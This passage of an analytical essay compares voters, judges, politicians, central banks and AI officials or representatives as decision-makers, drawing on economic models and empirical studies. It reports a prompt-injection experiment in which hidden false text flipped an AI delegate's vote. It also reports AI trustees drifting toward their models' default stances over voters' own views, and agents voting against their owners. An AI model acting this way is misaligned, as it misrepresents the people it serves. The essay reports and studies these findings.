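| Voters, by referendum | 2p | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Judge | 2π | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Politician who panders | p + π | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Politician who follows her own preferences | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Politician whom voters soon judge by results | 1 + π | 1.70 | 1.60 |

### What elections add

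Elections do more good when politicians care less about keeping their jobs. Such a politician does what she wants in the first period, as a judge would, but her choice gives voters some evidence about her goals.

With π at 0.7 and p at 0.6, an average of 54 out of 100 such politicians choose the popular policy, and 42 of those (78%) share the voters' goals. Of the 46 who choose the unpopular policy, 28 (61%) share them. Voters re-elect the first group and replace the second with newcomers, who each have a 70% chance of sharing their goals. Although voters remove 28 politicians who shared their goals and chose correctly, the chance of a correct second decision rises from 70% to about 74%, and the expected number of correct decisions out of two rises from 1.40 to 1.44. Under the model's assumptions, voters always do better with a politician who doesn't pander than with a judge, but when π is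 0.6 and p is 0.7, a referendum is still better than both.

The gain is much larger if voters quickly learn whether a decision was right. A politician who wants to keep her job then has a reason to choose the better policy even if she prefers the other, because voters may find out and remove her. If she values staying in office three times as much as getting her way now, she will choose the better policy whenever the chance that voters learn the truth in time is more than one in three. Her first decision is then certain to be right, and the expected total is 1 + π, or 1.7 in the original example. This certainty depends on the model having only two periods. Maskin and Tirole find that the threat of removal improves behaviour less reliably in a version with a continuing series of officials.

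This result bears on disaster preparedness, where voters seem to want prevention but fail to reward it. A judge in charge of flood defence wouldn't depend on their votes. But the model also suggests that elected politicians could stay in charge if voters were told what the spending achieved. Maskin and Tirole give the US General Accounting Office as an example of an independent body that evaluates officials without taking over their decisions.

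They find the case for a judge strongest when voters know little about the question, information is expensive and results take a long time to appear. The cost of information matters because a politician who pays for research may lose her job for acting on it, whereas she can learn what is popular from a cheap poll. They also conclude that judges should have less discretion than politicians. Suppose π is 0.7, p is 0.6 and leaving things as they are is worth 0.71 points a period. A judge's own choice would be worth only 0.70, so the law should make her leave things alone. A politician should be free to choose, because her first choice also helps voters decide whether to keep her, which raises the average value over the two periods to about 0.72.

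Maskin and Tirole also make a separate argument for judges, that politicians who depend on a majority may neglect serious harm to a minority. This can justify taking a decision away from voters who are not mistaken about their own interests.

### Which tasks suit bureaucrats

Maskin and Tirole assume that some officials want what the public wants. Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), drop that assumption and ask what makes officials work hard. In their model, the result of a policy is the official's ability plus her effort, and outsiders see only the result. A politician wants a result good enough to get her re-elected, and gains nothing by doing better. A top bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to her peers and future employers, so every improvement helps her.

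These motives respond in opposite ways to uncertainty about ability. If officials differ greatly in talent, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce one. The politician's re-election now depends more on how talented she turns out to be, so extra effort improves her chances less. If the variance of luck, which also affects results, and the other values in the model are all set to 1, raising the variance of ability from 1 to 4 increases the bureaucrat's reward for a little more effort from 0.5 to 0.8 and reduces the politician's from 0.28 to 0.18. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and varies a lot, while politicians suit tasks that most people could do if they tried.

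An earlier working paper, also titled *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, favours politicians where the public may change its mind and flexibility is valuable, and where a good policy has to compensate the people who lose from it. It favours bureaucrats where a small, powerful group has a lot at stake. Question 7 in Massachusetts had features of both kinds of decision. Estimating how many homes the measure would add was technical work, but deciding what to offer towns that lost control of their zoning was a job for a politician.

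Alesina and Tabellini's argument about redistribution is less obvious. A politician with 90 units to divide among three voters can give 45 to each of two and nothing to the third, and still win. A bureaucrat instructed to be fair would give each voter 30. People who didn't know which of the three they were going to be would prefer the bureaucrat, but only if the law could define fairness clearly enough for her to follow it. Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's research on two Indian commissions that distribute money to the states. The non-political commission followed the stated equity goals more closely than the one made up of politicians and members of the government.

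Governments don't necessarily delegate the tasks that they should according to these arguments. The politician in the model never wants to delegate redistribution, because it helps her build a majority. In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians like to delegate risky tasks so that somebody else takes the blame if things go wrong. A government's choice to delegate a decision is therefore poor evidence that delegating it was good for voters.

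### Why a well-meaning central bank can go wrong

Central banks are the most thoroughly studied case of taking a decision away from elected politicians. The usual argument for making them independent comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which shows that a policymaker with the right goals and full knowledge can still produce a bad result by choosing the best available policy at each moment. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, and it has little to do with ignorance.

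One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, however, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this protection, so they build, and the government ends up paying for it. A law against building there would have prevented the problem.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, work out the same problem for inflation. Surprise inflation can reduce unemployment for a while, but inflation that people expect does not. In their model the central banker wants exactly what the public wants, and the public would like unemployment to be lower than its normal level, which taxes and unemployment benefits have pushed up. The rate at which inflation settles is

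inflation = s × w × (normal unemployment − desired unemployment)

where s is the number of points of unemployment that one point of surprise inflation removes, and w is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation.

Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, the public would like 3%, and s and w are both 1. The loss in a year is the squared distance of unemployment from 3% plus the square of inflation. If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 2² + 0² = 4. But the banker can do better by creating 1% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 4% and the loss to 1² + 1² = 2. People anticipate this and expect 1%, so her best choice becomes 1.5%. Expectations keep rising until they reach 2%, where she no longer gains by going higher. Unemployment is then back at 5%, inflation is 2%, and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8, twice what it would have been if she could have made a binding promise of zero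 inflation.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she gives inflation four times the public's weight, w falls to one quarter and inflation settles at 0.5%. By the public's own standard, the loss falls from 8 to 4.25. But she does too little to protect jobs when a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices, hits the economy. Rogoff therefore finds that the ideal banker puts a large but limited extra weight on inflation.

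The conservative banker serves the public better because she does not share its goals, which is a problem for Maskin and Tirole's π. Other research found ways to get a similar benefit without her. Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) shows that a banker's concern for her reputation can partly replace a formal rule, although this works less well when she gives little weight to the future. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, under some conditions, the government can keep an ordinary banker and lower her inflation target to offset her overshooting. For example, if she would overshoot any target by two points, a target of −2% would produce zero inflation without making her neglect employment.

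### Does independence lower inflation?

Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli studied central bank laws and inflation in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. They estimate that moving from the lowest quarter of an index of legal independence to the highest reduces long-run annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque also used data on 155 countries in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (2025), and found that reforms restrained money supply growth too. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and the effects were strongest in democracies.

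It is harder to establish whether independence caused these improvements. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), critics argue that globalization and a generally calm economy may have held inflation down during the same period. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that countries often reformed their central banks in response to high inflation, which might have fallen from its peak anyway. They also note that the correlation between independence and inflation seems to have weakened as more countries adopted inflation targets and world trade grew.

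To deal with this, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which helps predict reform but should affect inflation only through reform. The method is reasonable, but its result is reliable only if that assumption holds. They concede that earlier studies conflict, and cite an analysis by Rossi, Schomaker and Baumann subtitled "Weak causality at best".

The index also measures legal independence, which may differ from independence in practice. Binder found that about 10% of 118 central banks came under political pressure in an average year during the 2010s, including some with high legal independence (cited in a policy brief by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, 2025). In many countries, governments have dismissed central bank governors before their terms ended. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, whose work the brief discusses, argue that reform achieves little where leaders can ignore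 it. They argue that it also achieves little where other institutions already restrain leaders, because policy there was never very bad.

Central bank independence probably lowers inflation where governments respect it, but the exact figures are less certain. Some of the research also comes from central banks, which have an interest in the answer. The European Central Bank published the study of money growth, and one of the economists who produced the inflation estimates works at the Central Bank of Ireland.

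Even if the estimates are right, central banking is an unusually favourable case for delegation. Most people dislike high inflation, so legislators can set a fairly narrow goal. Statistical offices publish inflation figures regularly, and outside economists can compare them with the target. Legislators can also change the bank's instructions. Romelli (2025) counts 2,490 changes to central bank laws between 1923 and 2023, of which more than 370 altered the bank's independence. In Britain, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, which separates the goal from the technical work as Alesina and Tabellini's argument suggests.

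Few of these advantages apply to housing. Residents disagree about the goal, and the effects of a change take years to show. Maskin and Tirole's model favours unaccountable officials when results are slow to appear, but it takes as given the probability π that an official shares the public's goals. In practice, people need to see results to judge that probability. The success of central banks, whose results appear fairly quickly, is therefore weak evidence for delegation in areas where nobody can check the official's work for decades.

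### What changes when the official is an AI

The comparison between π and p still applies when the official is an AI, but π has to account for the AI's accuracy as well as its goals. Maskin and Tirole's official always knows which policy is better, and nobody can assume that of an AI. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of having the right goals and identifies the better policy 80% of the time. It chooses correctly if its goals and its analysis are both right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out. Its probability of choosing correctly is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, barely above the voters' 0.6. If its analysis is right only 75% of the time, it does no better than the voters.

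For human officials, π depends on who wants the job and how well voters can screen them. For an AI, it depends mainly on design, although the choice of goals is itself a political question. An AI built to do whatever voters favour would be right with probability p, like a referendum. Designers could test an AI on thousands of imaginary decisions before giving it any power, which would be impractical with a human candidate. Those tests would be informative only if the AI behaved the same way in office. Voters face the same problem with the pandering politician, because they cannot tell from her conduct before the election what she will do after it.

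An AI need not want to be re-elected or to impress future employers. Without those motives, it has no reason of its own to pander, but the threat of removal won't improve its decisions either, so it can't achieve the result of 1 + π. Alesina and Tabellini's comparison is also much less applicable, since it depends on what motivates people to make an effort. However, the company that supplies the AI still wants the government to renew its contract. If voters judge the system by whether they like its decisions, the company has a reason to train it to pander by making popular ones.

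Voters can still benefit from being able to replace a bad official when that official is an AI. An AI that doesn't care about keeping its post resembles the politician who follows her own preferences, and voters did better with her than with a judge because they could remove her. But the model assumes that a replacement's chance of sharing the voters' goals doesn't depend on whether its predecessor shared them. A new version of an AI from the same company, trained in much the same way, may well have the same fault as the old one.

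Using one AI for many decisions is also risky, even if its average performance is good. If π is 0.7, two independently chosen officials who make one decision each will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time. A single official who makes both decisions will get both right 70% of the time and both wrong 30% of the time. Both arrangements average 1.4 correct decisions, but the single official is more than three times as likely to get both wrong. A country that used the same AI in every ministry would take this risk across many more decisions.

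AI can make analysis cheaper without being given power. Politicians in the model avoid research partly because it is expensive, so cheaper forecasts would help those willing to act on them, but would do little for a politician who plans to follow the polls regardless.

The time-inconsistency problem applies fully to an AI, because it arises even when the policymaker has the right goals and complete knowledge. An AI that chose the best policy afresh each month would build the levees once the houses were there, and people would build the houses because they expected it to. A fixed public rule could solve this, but only if people believed that the government wouldn't reprogram the system as soon as the rule became inconvenient. Central bank laws deal with the problem by letting legislators change the bank's goal while making it harder for them to interfere with a particular interest rate decision.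 An AI official would need a similar division, with strict limits on who could alter its individual decisions and a workable way for elected politicians to change its goal.

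## Does an AI representative that copies a voter also copy the voter's mistakes?

An AI official needs a goal, and voters who disagree about policy will probably disagree about the goal too. A personal AI representative avoids this problem by taking its goals from the one person it represents. The best-known version is augmented democracy, Hidalgo's 2018 plan to give every citizen a bot that negotiates and approves laws. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places it between representative and direct democracy, because citizens would have a say on individual policies while software did most of the work.

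Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a similar system in which every citizen would have an AI agent that reads each bill and votes on it. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in to vote themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes another, for ballots with hundreds of questions. The proxy would vote without asking when its owner's past behaviour clearly pointed to an answer, and would check with the owner otherwise. These proposals mostly follow the delegate model, although Lavi also wants agents to bring expertise, as a lawyer does, which would require them to use some judgment of their own.

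### How to build a copy of a voter

A designer first needs a record of what the person thinks, such as survey answers, past votes, choices between pairs of policies or an interview transcript. The simplest method is to put this record into a language model's instructions and ask how the person would vote. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues did this with a written biography of each voter, and the model returned a yes or no with a reason. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means retraining part of the model on examples of people's choices so that it learns which kinds of people prefer which policies.

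Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, work out the remaining steps for mutual funds, whose managers vote on company resolutions on behalf of their investors. Some funds now let investors choose from a short list of ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors in Vanguard's trial did so. Under the proposal, an AI would estimate the probability that each investor supports a resolution, and the fund would add up the estimates:

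support = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ

where vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the investor says yes. In an election every v would be the same.

The fund could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, which can greatly change the result. If ten investors with equal shares each have a 60% chance of supporting a resolution, adding the probabilities gives 60% support, while rounding them first gives 100%.

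### How well do the predictions match?

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. One choice was between investment in clean energy and a programme of subsidised pharmacies. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were each right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

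Gudiño and his co-authors compared the language models with a "bundle rule", a more demanding test than chance, which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the bundle rule. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule can't make a prediction. They therefore captured something about people's preferences beyond which side they were on.

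The test is weaker evidence about personal representatives, because the models had never seen any past choices by the people they were predicting. A representative with more information about its owner might do better. But all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates more accurately than everyone else. Swapping the order of the two policies sometimes changed a model's answer. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis reports the same accuracy figures, but its first chapter is based on this study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

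Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of ballot. For *Generative AI voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras created more than 50,000 AI voters from the profiles of real people. In American presidential elections with two candidates, the AI and human votes matched 84.5% of the time. In a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents divided ten points among their favourites from 33 local projects, the AI and the human agreed on 5.7% of comparisons between two options. The figure was 28% for a hypothetical version of the vote in a survey of residents. A conventional neural network did slightly better than the language models overall.

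A personal interview doesn't guarantee a good copy either. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Fleming and Mayhew, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall describes an experiment he ran with thirty undergraduates. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. In class, each student then taught an AI agent about their views, and the researchers compared the agents' votes with the students' own. On average, an agent's vote matched its student's 62% of the time. Two agents matched on all ten proposals, which would be very unlikely if every agent were guessing. One of those two students had asked her agent for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him.

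The average beats a coin toss but is still unimpressive. If the class had split 70 to 30 on a typical proposal, an agent that always voted with the class majority, regardless of its owner's views, would have matched its owner's vote 70% of the time. The two perfect scores suggest that a good interview may help a lot, but ten votes per student are too few to show which kind of interview works.

### What happens when officials add up the predictions

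An AI that predicts individuals badly can still predict the result of a vote, and one that predicts them fairly well can get the result wrong. The outcome depends on whether its errors favour one side. If a share s of voters support a policy, and the AI is right about a share a of the supporters and a share b of the opponents, then

predicted support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Suppose 60% of voters favour a mistaken policy, and the AI correctly predicts the votes of 75% of the people on each side. Out of every 100 voters, it correctly records 45 of the 60 supporters as voting yes and wrongly records 10 of the 40 opponents as voting yes, so the policy passes with 55%. When the AI is equally accurate about both sides and does better than chance, its errors reduce the majority's lead but don't reverse it in a large electorate. Making the AI more accurate would increase the mistaken policy's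 lead, giving it 58% of the vote at 90% accuracy and 60% with perfect predictions.

Now suppose 45% of voters favour a policy, and the AI is right about 90% of supporters but only 60% of opponents. Out of every 100 voters, it records yes votes for 40.5 of the 45 supporters and 22 of the 55 opponents, so the policy passes with 62.5% although most voters oppose it. The AI is right about 73.5% of individuals, almost the same as in the first example, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The AI has introduced a mistake if the policy is bad and accidentally corrected one if it is good, but even then the same bias could do harm in the next vote.

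There is good evidence that real systems make lopsided errors. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two language models to predict how respondents to a large academic survey had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American presidential elections. The predictions were about 85% accurate, yet the predicted vote share of some demographic groups was wrong by ten percentage points or more. If 85% of the predictions for a group are right, a ten-point error means the model wrongly assigned about 12.5% of the group to one party and only about 2.5% to the other.

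These errors were hard to remove. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer did not help, because repetition doesn't correct a model that consistently misjudges a voter. Instructing the model to be fair could double the error for a group. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. Designers therefore can't assume that either more or less personal information will make the copies fairer. They would have to compare predictions with real votes, which may not exist for a new policy.

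### Representatives at work

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives act for real users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps written notes on the answers. It regularly looks for open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed group statements, including some written by other agents. A voting rule picks the winner. By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

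The opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were suspiciously similar. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. The average similarity between these opinions within a discussion was 0.745 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. Agents with longer notes on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar.

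Low and colleagues suggest that the language models may have been supplying their default stances, the positions they take on policies when nobody asks them to represent anyone. An agent with little information about its voter may fall back on its model's default stance. Thousands of representatives would then behave like voters who all copy one newspaper. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions followed an interview about the topic, and varied opinions aren't necessarily accurate. But this explanation fits the finding that longer notes didn't help.

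Hidalgo's bots would also have to negotiate, which the students' agents in Hall's class did badly. Each agent received 100 tokens to trade for votes on three contested proposals, while its owner watched but could not intervene. One agent voted against every one of its owner's preferences. Another changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. Many agents paid others that were already going to vote their way. One agent did sell its vote on a minor issue and spend the proceeds on issues that mattered more to its owner, but Hall and colleagues say this may have been luck. The agents could roughly identify what their owners wanted, but few could identify how much the owners wanted it or what they would give up for it.

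People who write proposals could also manipulate the agents. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes giving an AI his views on corporate governance and asking it about a shareholder proposal on human rights risks in Microsoft's AI business. It recommended voting no, for the same reasons he would have given. He then added text, invisible to human readers, that falsely described the measure as widely supported by large investors, and the AI switched to yes. Hall says advanced models often detect such tricks, but not always.

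Hall also built an adviser that imitated ISS, a firm that tells investors how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but he got it to reverse its advice on one by adding a visible passage about support from big investors. A campaign that found a phrase with this effect could move every representative that used the same model, producing the kind of one-sided error that changes results.

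### Which mistakes can a copy correct?

The strongest case for AI representatives concerns people who don't vote. Suppose 55% of citizens oppose a policy that would harm them, but only 40% of opponents vote, compared with 60% of supporters. Out of every 100 citizens, 27 vote yes and 22 vote no, so the policy passes. Now suppose everyone who stayed home gets an AI representative, which predicts their vote correctly 75% of the time whether they support or oppose the policy. The representatives add 21.75 yes votes and 29.25 no votes, and the policy loses 48.75 to 51.25. Even mediocre copies can therefore correct a mistake caused by uneven turnout. But if they are right about 90% of absent supporters and only 60% of absent opponents, as in the earlier example, the policy still passes with about 56% of the vote.

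Turnout is often low enough for this to matter. In Aarau's budget vote, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents took part, or about 12% (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). In their study of AI voters, Majumdar and colleagues simulated even lower turnout by removing people who seemed likely to abstain because they had weak digital skills, little interest in politics or little trust in institutions. AI representatives helped restore the original result, and they helped more when they stood in for these people than for voters removed at random. They also worked better when the city chose projects by a proportional method, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget, than when it funded the most popular projects.

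This is encouraging, but the "abstainers" in the study had left a record of what they wanted. People who never vote or answer surveys may differ from them, and nobody can check a prediction against a vote that a person never cast. Some people also abstain to send a message, as Pournaras points out, and an AI that voted for them would erase that message.

The Brazilian study provides some evidence that copies can supply opinions missing from a poll. A random sample of about 13 of the 267 volunteers captured roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding AI predictions for another fifth of the volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the group, adding predictions gained only seven to ten percentage points, so copies are most useful when few people have been polled.

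AI copies of voters could also correct mistakes caused by inattention. California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot was 128 pages long, and Hall says most voters he knows research the main contests, then guess or leave blanks further down. An AI can read the last measure as carefully as the first. Whether this helps depends on what the AI learned from. If a tired voter who wants lower rents has often voted against new housing because the ballot wording confused her, an AI trained on her past votes will learn to vote against it too. An AI that works from her stated goals might avoid the mistake.

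Such a correction would count as an error in the usual accuracy tests, because they compare the AI's vote with the voter's. In Hall's class, an agent that applied a student's principles more carefully than the student had in the survey would have scored lower. Some of the measured inaccuracy may therefore be improvement, but the scores don't show how much.

Finally, AI representatives could separate policies that parties offer as a package. Suppose there are five voters, three issues and two parties. Three voters agree with party X on two issues and with party Y on one, which is a different issue for each voter. The other two agree with Y on everything. If everyone votes for the party they agree with on more issues, X wins by three to two, yet three of the five voters prefer Y's position on each issue. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox. Representatives that voted on each issue separately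 would enact what the majority wants, and the Brazilian results suggest that they could predict some of the preferences that party labels hide. The gain would be smaller if the issues depended on one another, as taxes and spending do, because voters might choose a combination that the government can't afford.

### Why sincere false beliefs survive

None of this helps when people vote for a bad policy because they are wrong about what it does. A voter might support Question 7 because she greatly overestimates how many homes it would add. An AI representative that asks for her opinion will learn that she supports the measure and will vote yes. A longer interview would only make it more certain of her support. The proxy that AI Frontiers describes would not check with her first, because it asks questions when it is unsure what its owner wants, and her answer is clear. It could tell her about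 the Tufts estimate before voting, but it would then be acting as an adviser, and an adviser may tell users what they like to hear.

Representing everybody could make this problem worse. If people who now abstain are more likely to hold a false belief than people who vote, adding their predicted votes could turn a sound decision into a mistake, even though the result would reflect the electorate more accurately. Having representatives vote on hundreds of questions would also give a widespread error more chances to become law.

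Lavi worries that the public can be misled, and that agents that get their information online would be exposed to the same falsehoods. She suggests making the most important laws harder to change, as constitutions already are. That would limit the damage from short-lived mistakes, though it would also protect any mistakes already written into those laws. She also mentions letting citizens choose their agents' sources of information. This respects their independence, but a person who got a false belief from a website might well choose that website for the agent.

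Sometimes a voter has no settled opinion to copy. Hall and his co-authors report that they were often unsure what they thought about an issue, and that it sometimes felt as if they were letting Claude do the thinking. In such cases, the questions an AI asks can shape the answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by the builders of Habermolt, gives the example of a parent who leans towards banning social media for children under 15 after answering a question about children's mental health, but leans against the ban after a question about whether the state should control what teenagers do online. If a representative records either answer as the parent's view, it could vote on every similar law based on a passing reaction.

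### When the profile goes out of date

Correcting a mistake often requires a voter to change her mind. If she casts her own ballot, she then only has to vote differently next time, but an AI representative will keep casting her old vote until she updates its record of her views or it detects the change.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on Habermolt had ever revised an opinion, although they could edit anything their agents had written and the site sent each of them a weekly email about an action that seemed likely to misrepresent them. A correction usually changed the agent's notes and therefore its future opinions, but the site had no way to correct what the agent had already said in similar discussions. It also couldn't distinguish an agent's misunderstanding from a user's change of mind.

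Suppose 60% of voters favour a policy and record that view with their AI representatives. The policy fails, and a quarter of its supporters turn against it, so real support drops to 45%. Suppose also that only 9% of the people who changed their minds update their profiles, which is about the share of Habermolt users who ever made a revision. Then 58.7% of the representatives still vote for the policy, and it stays in place even though most voters no longer support it.

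This example is deliberately pessimistic. Many Habermolt users may have had nothing to correct, and they had little reason to check because the discussions decided nothing important. People would probably pay more attention to an agent that voted on their taxes. But the appeal of such an agent is that voters would no longer have to follow every decision, so those who rely on it are unlikely to review their profiles often. AI Frontiers adds that people might start to believe the AI's version of their preferences. Even a review might then not reveal an error, because the voter would read the old opinion and agree with it.

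A designer could make profiles expire unless their owners renewed them. In the example, the outdated votes would then disappear and the policy could lose. But people who never renewed would stop being represented, and they would probably include many who don't vote now. Shortening the expiry period would remove more outdated opinions from the count but bring back the low turnout that the representatives were meant to solve.

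## Does an AI that judges on the voter's behalf choose better?

An AI copy of a voter repeats her sincere false beliefs, and it may keep voting on opinions she no longer holds. An AI trustee could avoid both problems, because it votes for what it judges to be good for her and can disregard her opinion of a measure. But it will correct her mistakes only if its judgement is better than hers. Fulay and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, an experiment comparing AI delegates with AI trustees.

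### How the experiment worked

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), with details of their work, family, health, religion and politics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration. They also voted on five policies where experts broadly agree, concerning carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in drinking water and school vaccination. Every policy appeared in two opposite wordings, so a model inclined to say yes would contradict itself.

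Each model first voted on whether a policy would benefit society, with no particular voter in mind, and these votes were its default stances. It then voted on each person's behalf, once as a delegate and once as a trustee. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the scores using α, the weight on the short term, as in the earlier example of the homeowner and Question 7.

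The trustee's vote can switch at a particular value of α. Suppose yes scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while no scores 60 and 50. Then yes totals 80 − 40α and no totals 50 + 10α, so the trustee votes yes when α is below 0.6 and no when it is above. In a second version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the researchers multiplied the score for period t, counting from 0, by α to the power t. In this version, unlike the first, a higher α gives the future more weight.

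One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would oppose universal healthcare because she is a fiscal conservative. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50, partly because her parents would need more care as they aged. The trustee's vote changes to yes when α, the weight given to the short term, falls below 0.5.

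GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren, would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored yes at 85 and 90 and no at 50 and 40. Yes therefore wins whatever the value of α, so patience played no part in the result. The trustee disagreed with the delegate because it considered different things. Its stated reasons covered the income Margaret would receive, but not her belief in self-reliance or the taxes that would pay for the pension. A trustee that reasons this way will favour most benefit programmes for most people who could claim from them.

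### What happened to the votes

On the contested policies, every model moved towards its own default stance when it acted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Those defaults were mostly liberal. For example, all four models favoured more immigration by default, and average support for it was 59% among the delegates and 92% among the trustees. On most policies with an expert consensus, the trustees were closer to the experts than the delegates were. Support for limits on carbon emissions, for instance, was 75% among the delegates and nearly 100% among the trustees.

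Votes for Republican profiles changed the most. On contested policies, the models' votes for Republicans matched the models' own defaults 19% of the time when they acted as delegates and nearly 62% when they acted as trustees. Agreement rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Weighted by each party's share of the sample, agreement rose by about 14 percentage points overall, with Republicans accounting for an increase of about 15 points and Democrats for a decrease of about two. Votes for people earning under $50,000 also moved much further than votes for those earning over $100,000.

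The trustees therefore made the electorate much more uniform, shrinking the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 73 points to 24. Some of that may have helped Republican voters, since their agreement with expert opinion on the consensus policies rose from 68% to 87%. But Republicans also lost most of their distinct vote on questions such as immigration, where there is no expert consensus that they were wrong.

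### Better judgement or a stronger pull?

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in these results, with trustees choosing better where experts agree but bringing in the model's biases where experts disagree. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that trustees drift towards the model's default vote on every subject without judging anything better. On the consensus policies, the default votes already agreed with the experts on 39 of 40 occasions, except for one of Claude Sonnet's answers on genetically modified food, so drifting towards them would also bring a trustee closer to the experts.

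Claude Sonnet shifted by about the same amount on contested policies (15 points) as on the others (17 points). That fits a general drift, although it doesn't rule out good judgement. Separating the two explanations would require policies on which a model's default contradicts a strong expert consensus, and the experiment had almost none. On such policies, a trustee with good judgement would move towards the experts, while one that drifts would move away from them.

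GPT-4o mini had a different problem as a trustee. It gave high scores to the effects of a yes vote, whatever the proposal. As a delegate it opposed higher tariffs for 64% of voters, in line with expert opinion, but as a trustee it opposed them for only 3%. When the proposal was worded the opposite way, the same trustee agreed for practically every voter that tariffs should stay low. It also voted both to allow genetically modified food and, for 97% of voters, to ban it.

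The same tendency probably explains much of GPT-4o mini's drift on contested policies. On nearly every contested statement where GPT-4o mini's default was no, its trustee agreed with that default less often than its delegate did. GPT-4o's drift is more convincing because it appeared in both wordings. Its support for increasing immigration rose from 66% to 98%, and its opposition to reducing immigration rose from 70% to 93%. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to produce stable scores. But Claude Haiku, which did better elsewhere, also contradicted itself on genetically modified food, voting to ban it for 86% of the voters for whom it voted to allow it.

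The invented voters are a more serious limitation. Republicans' delegate votes are a model's guesses about how Republicans vote. If those guesses exaggerate party differences, part of the 43-point shift corrects that exaggeration. Nobody can say whether a trustee served Maria well, because she is invented. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people whether they endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand its trade-offs. The four models are also several generations old.

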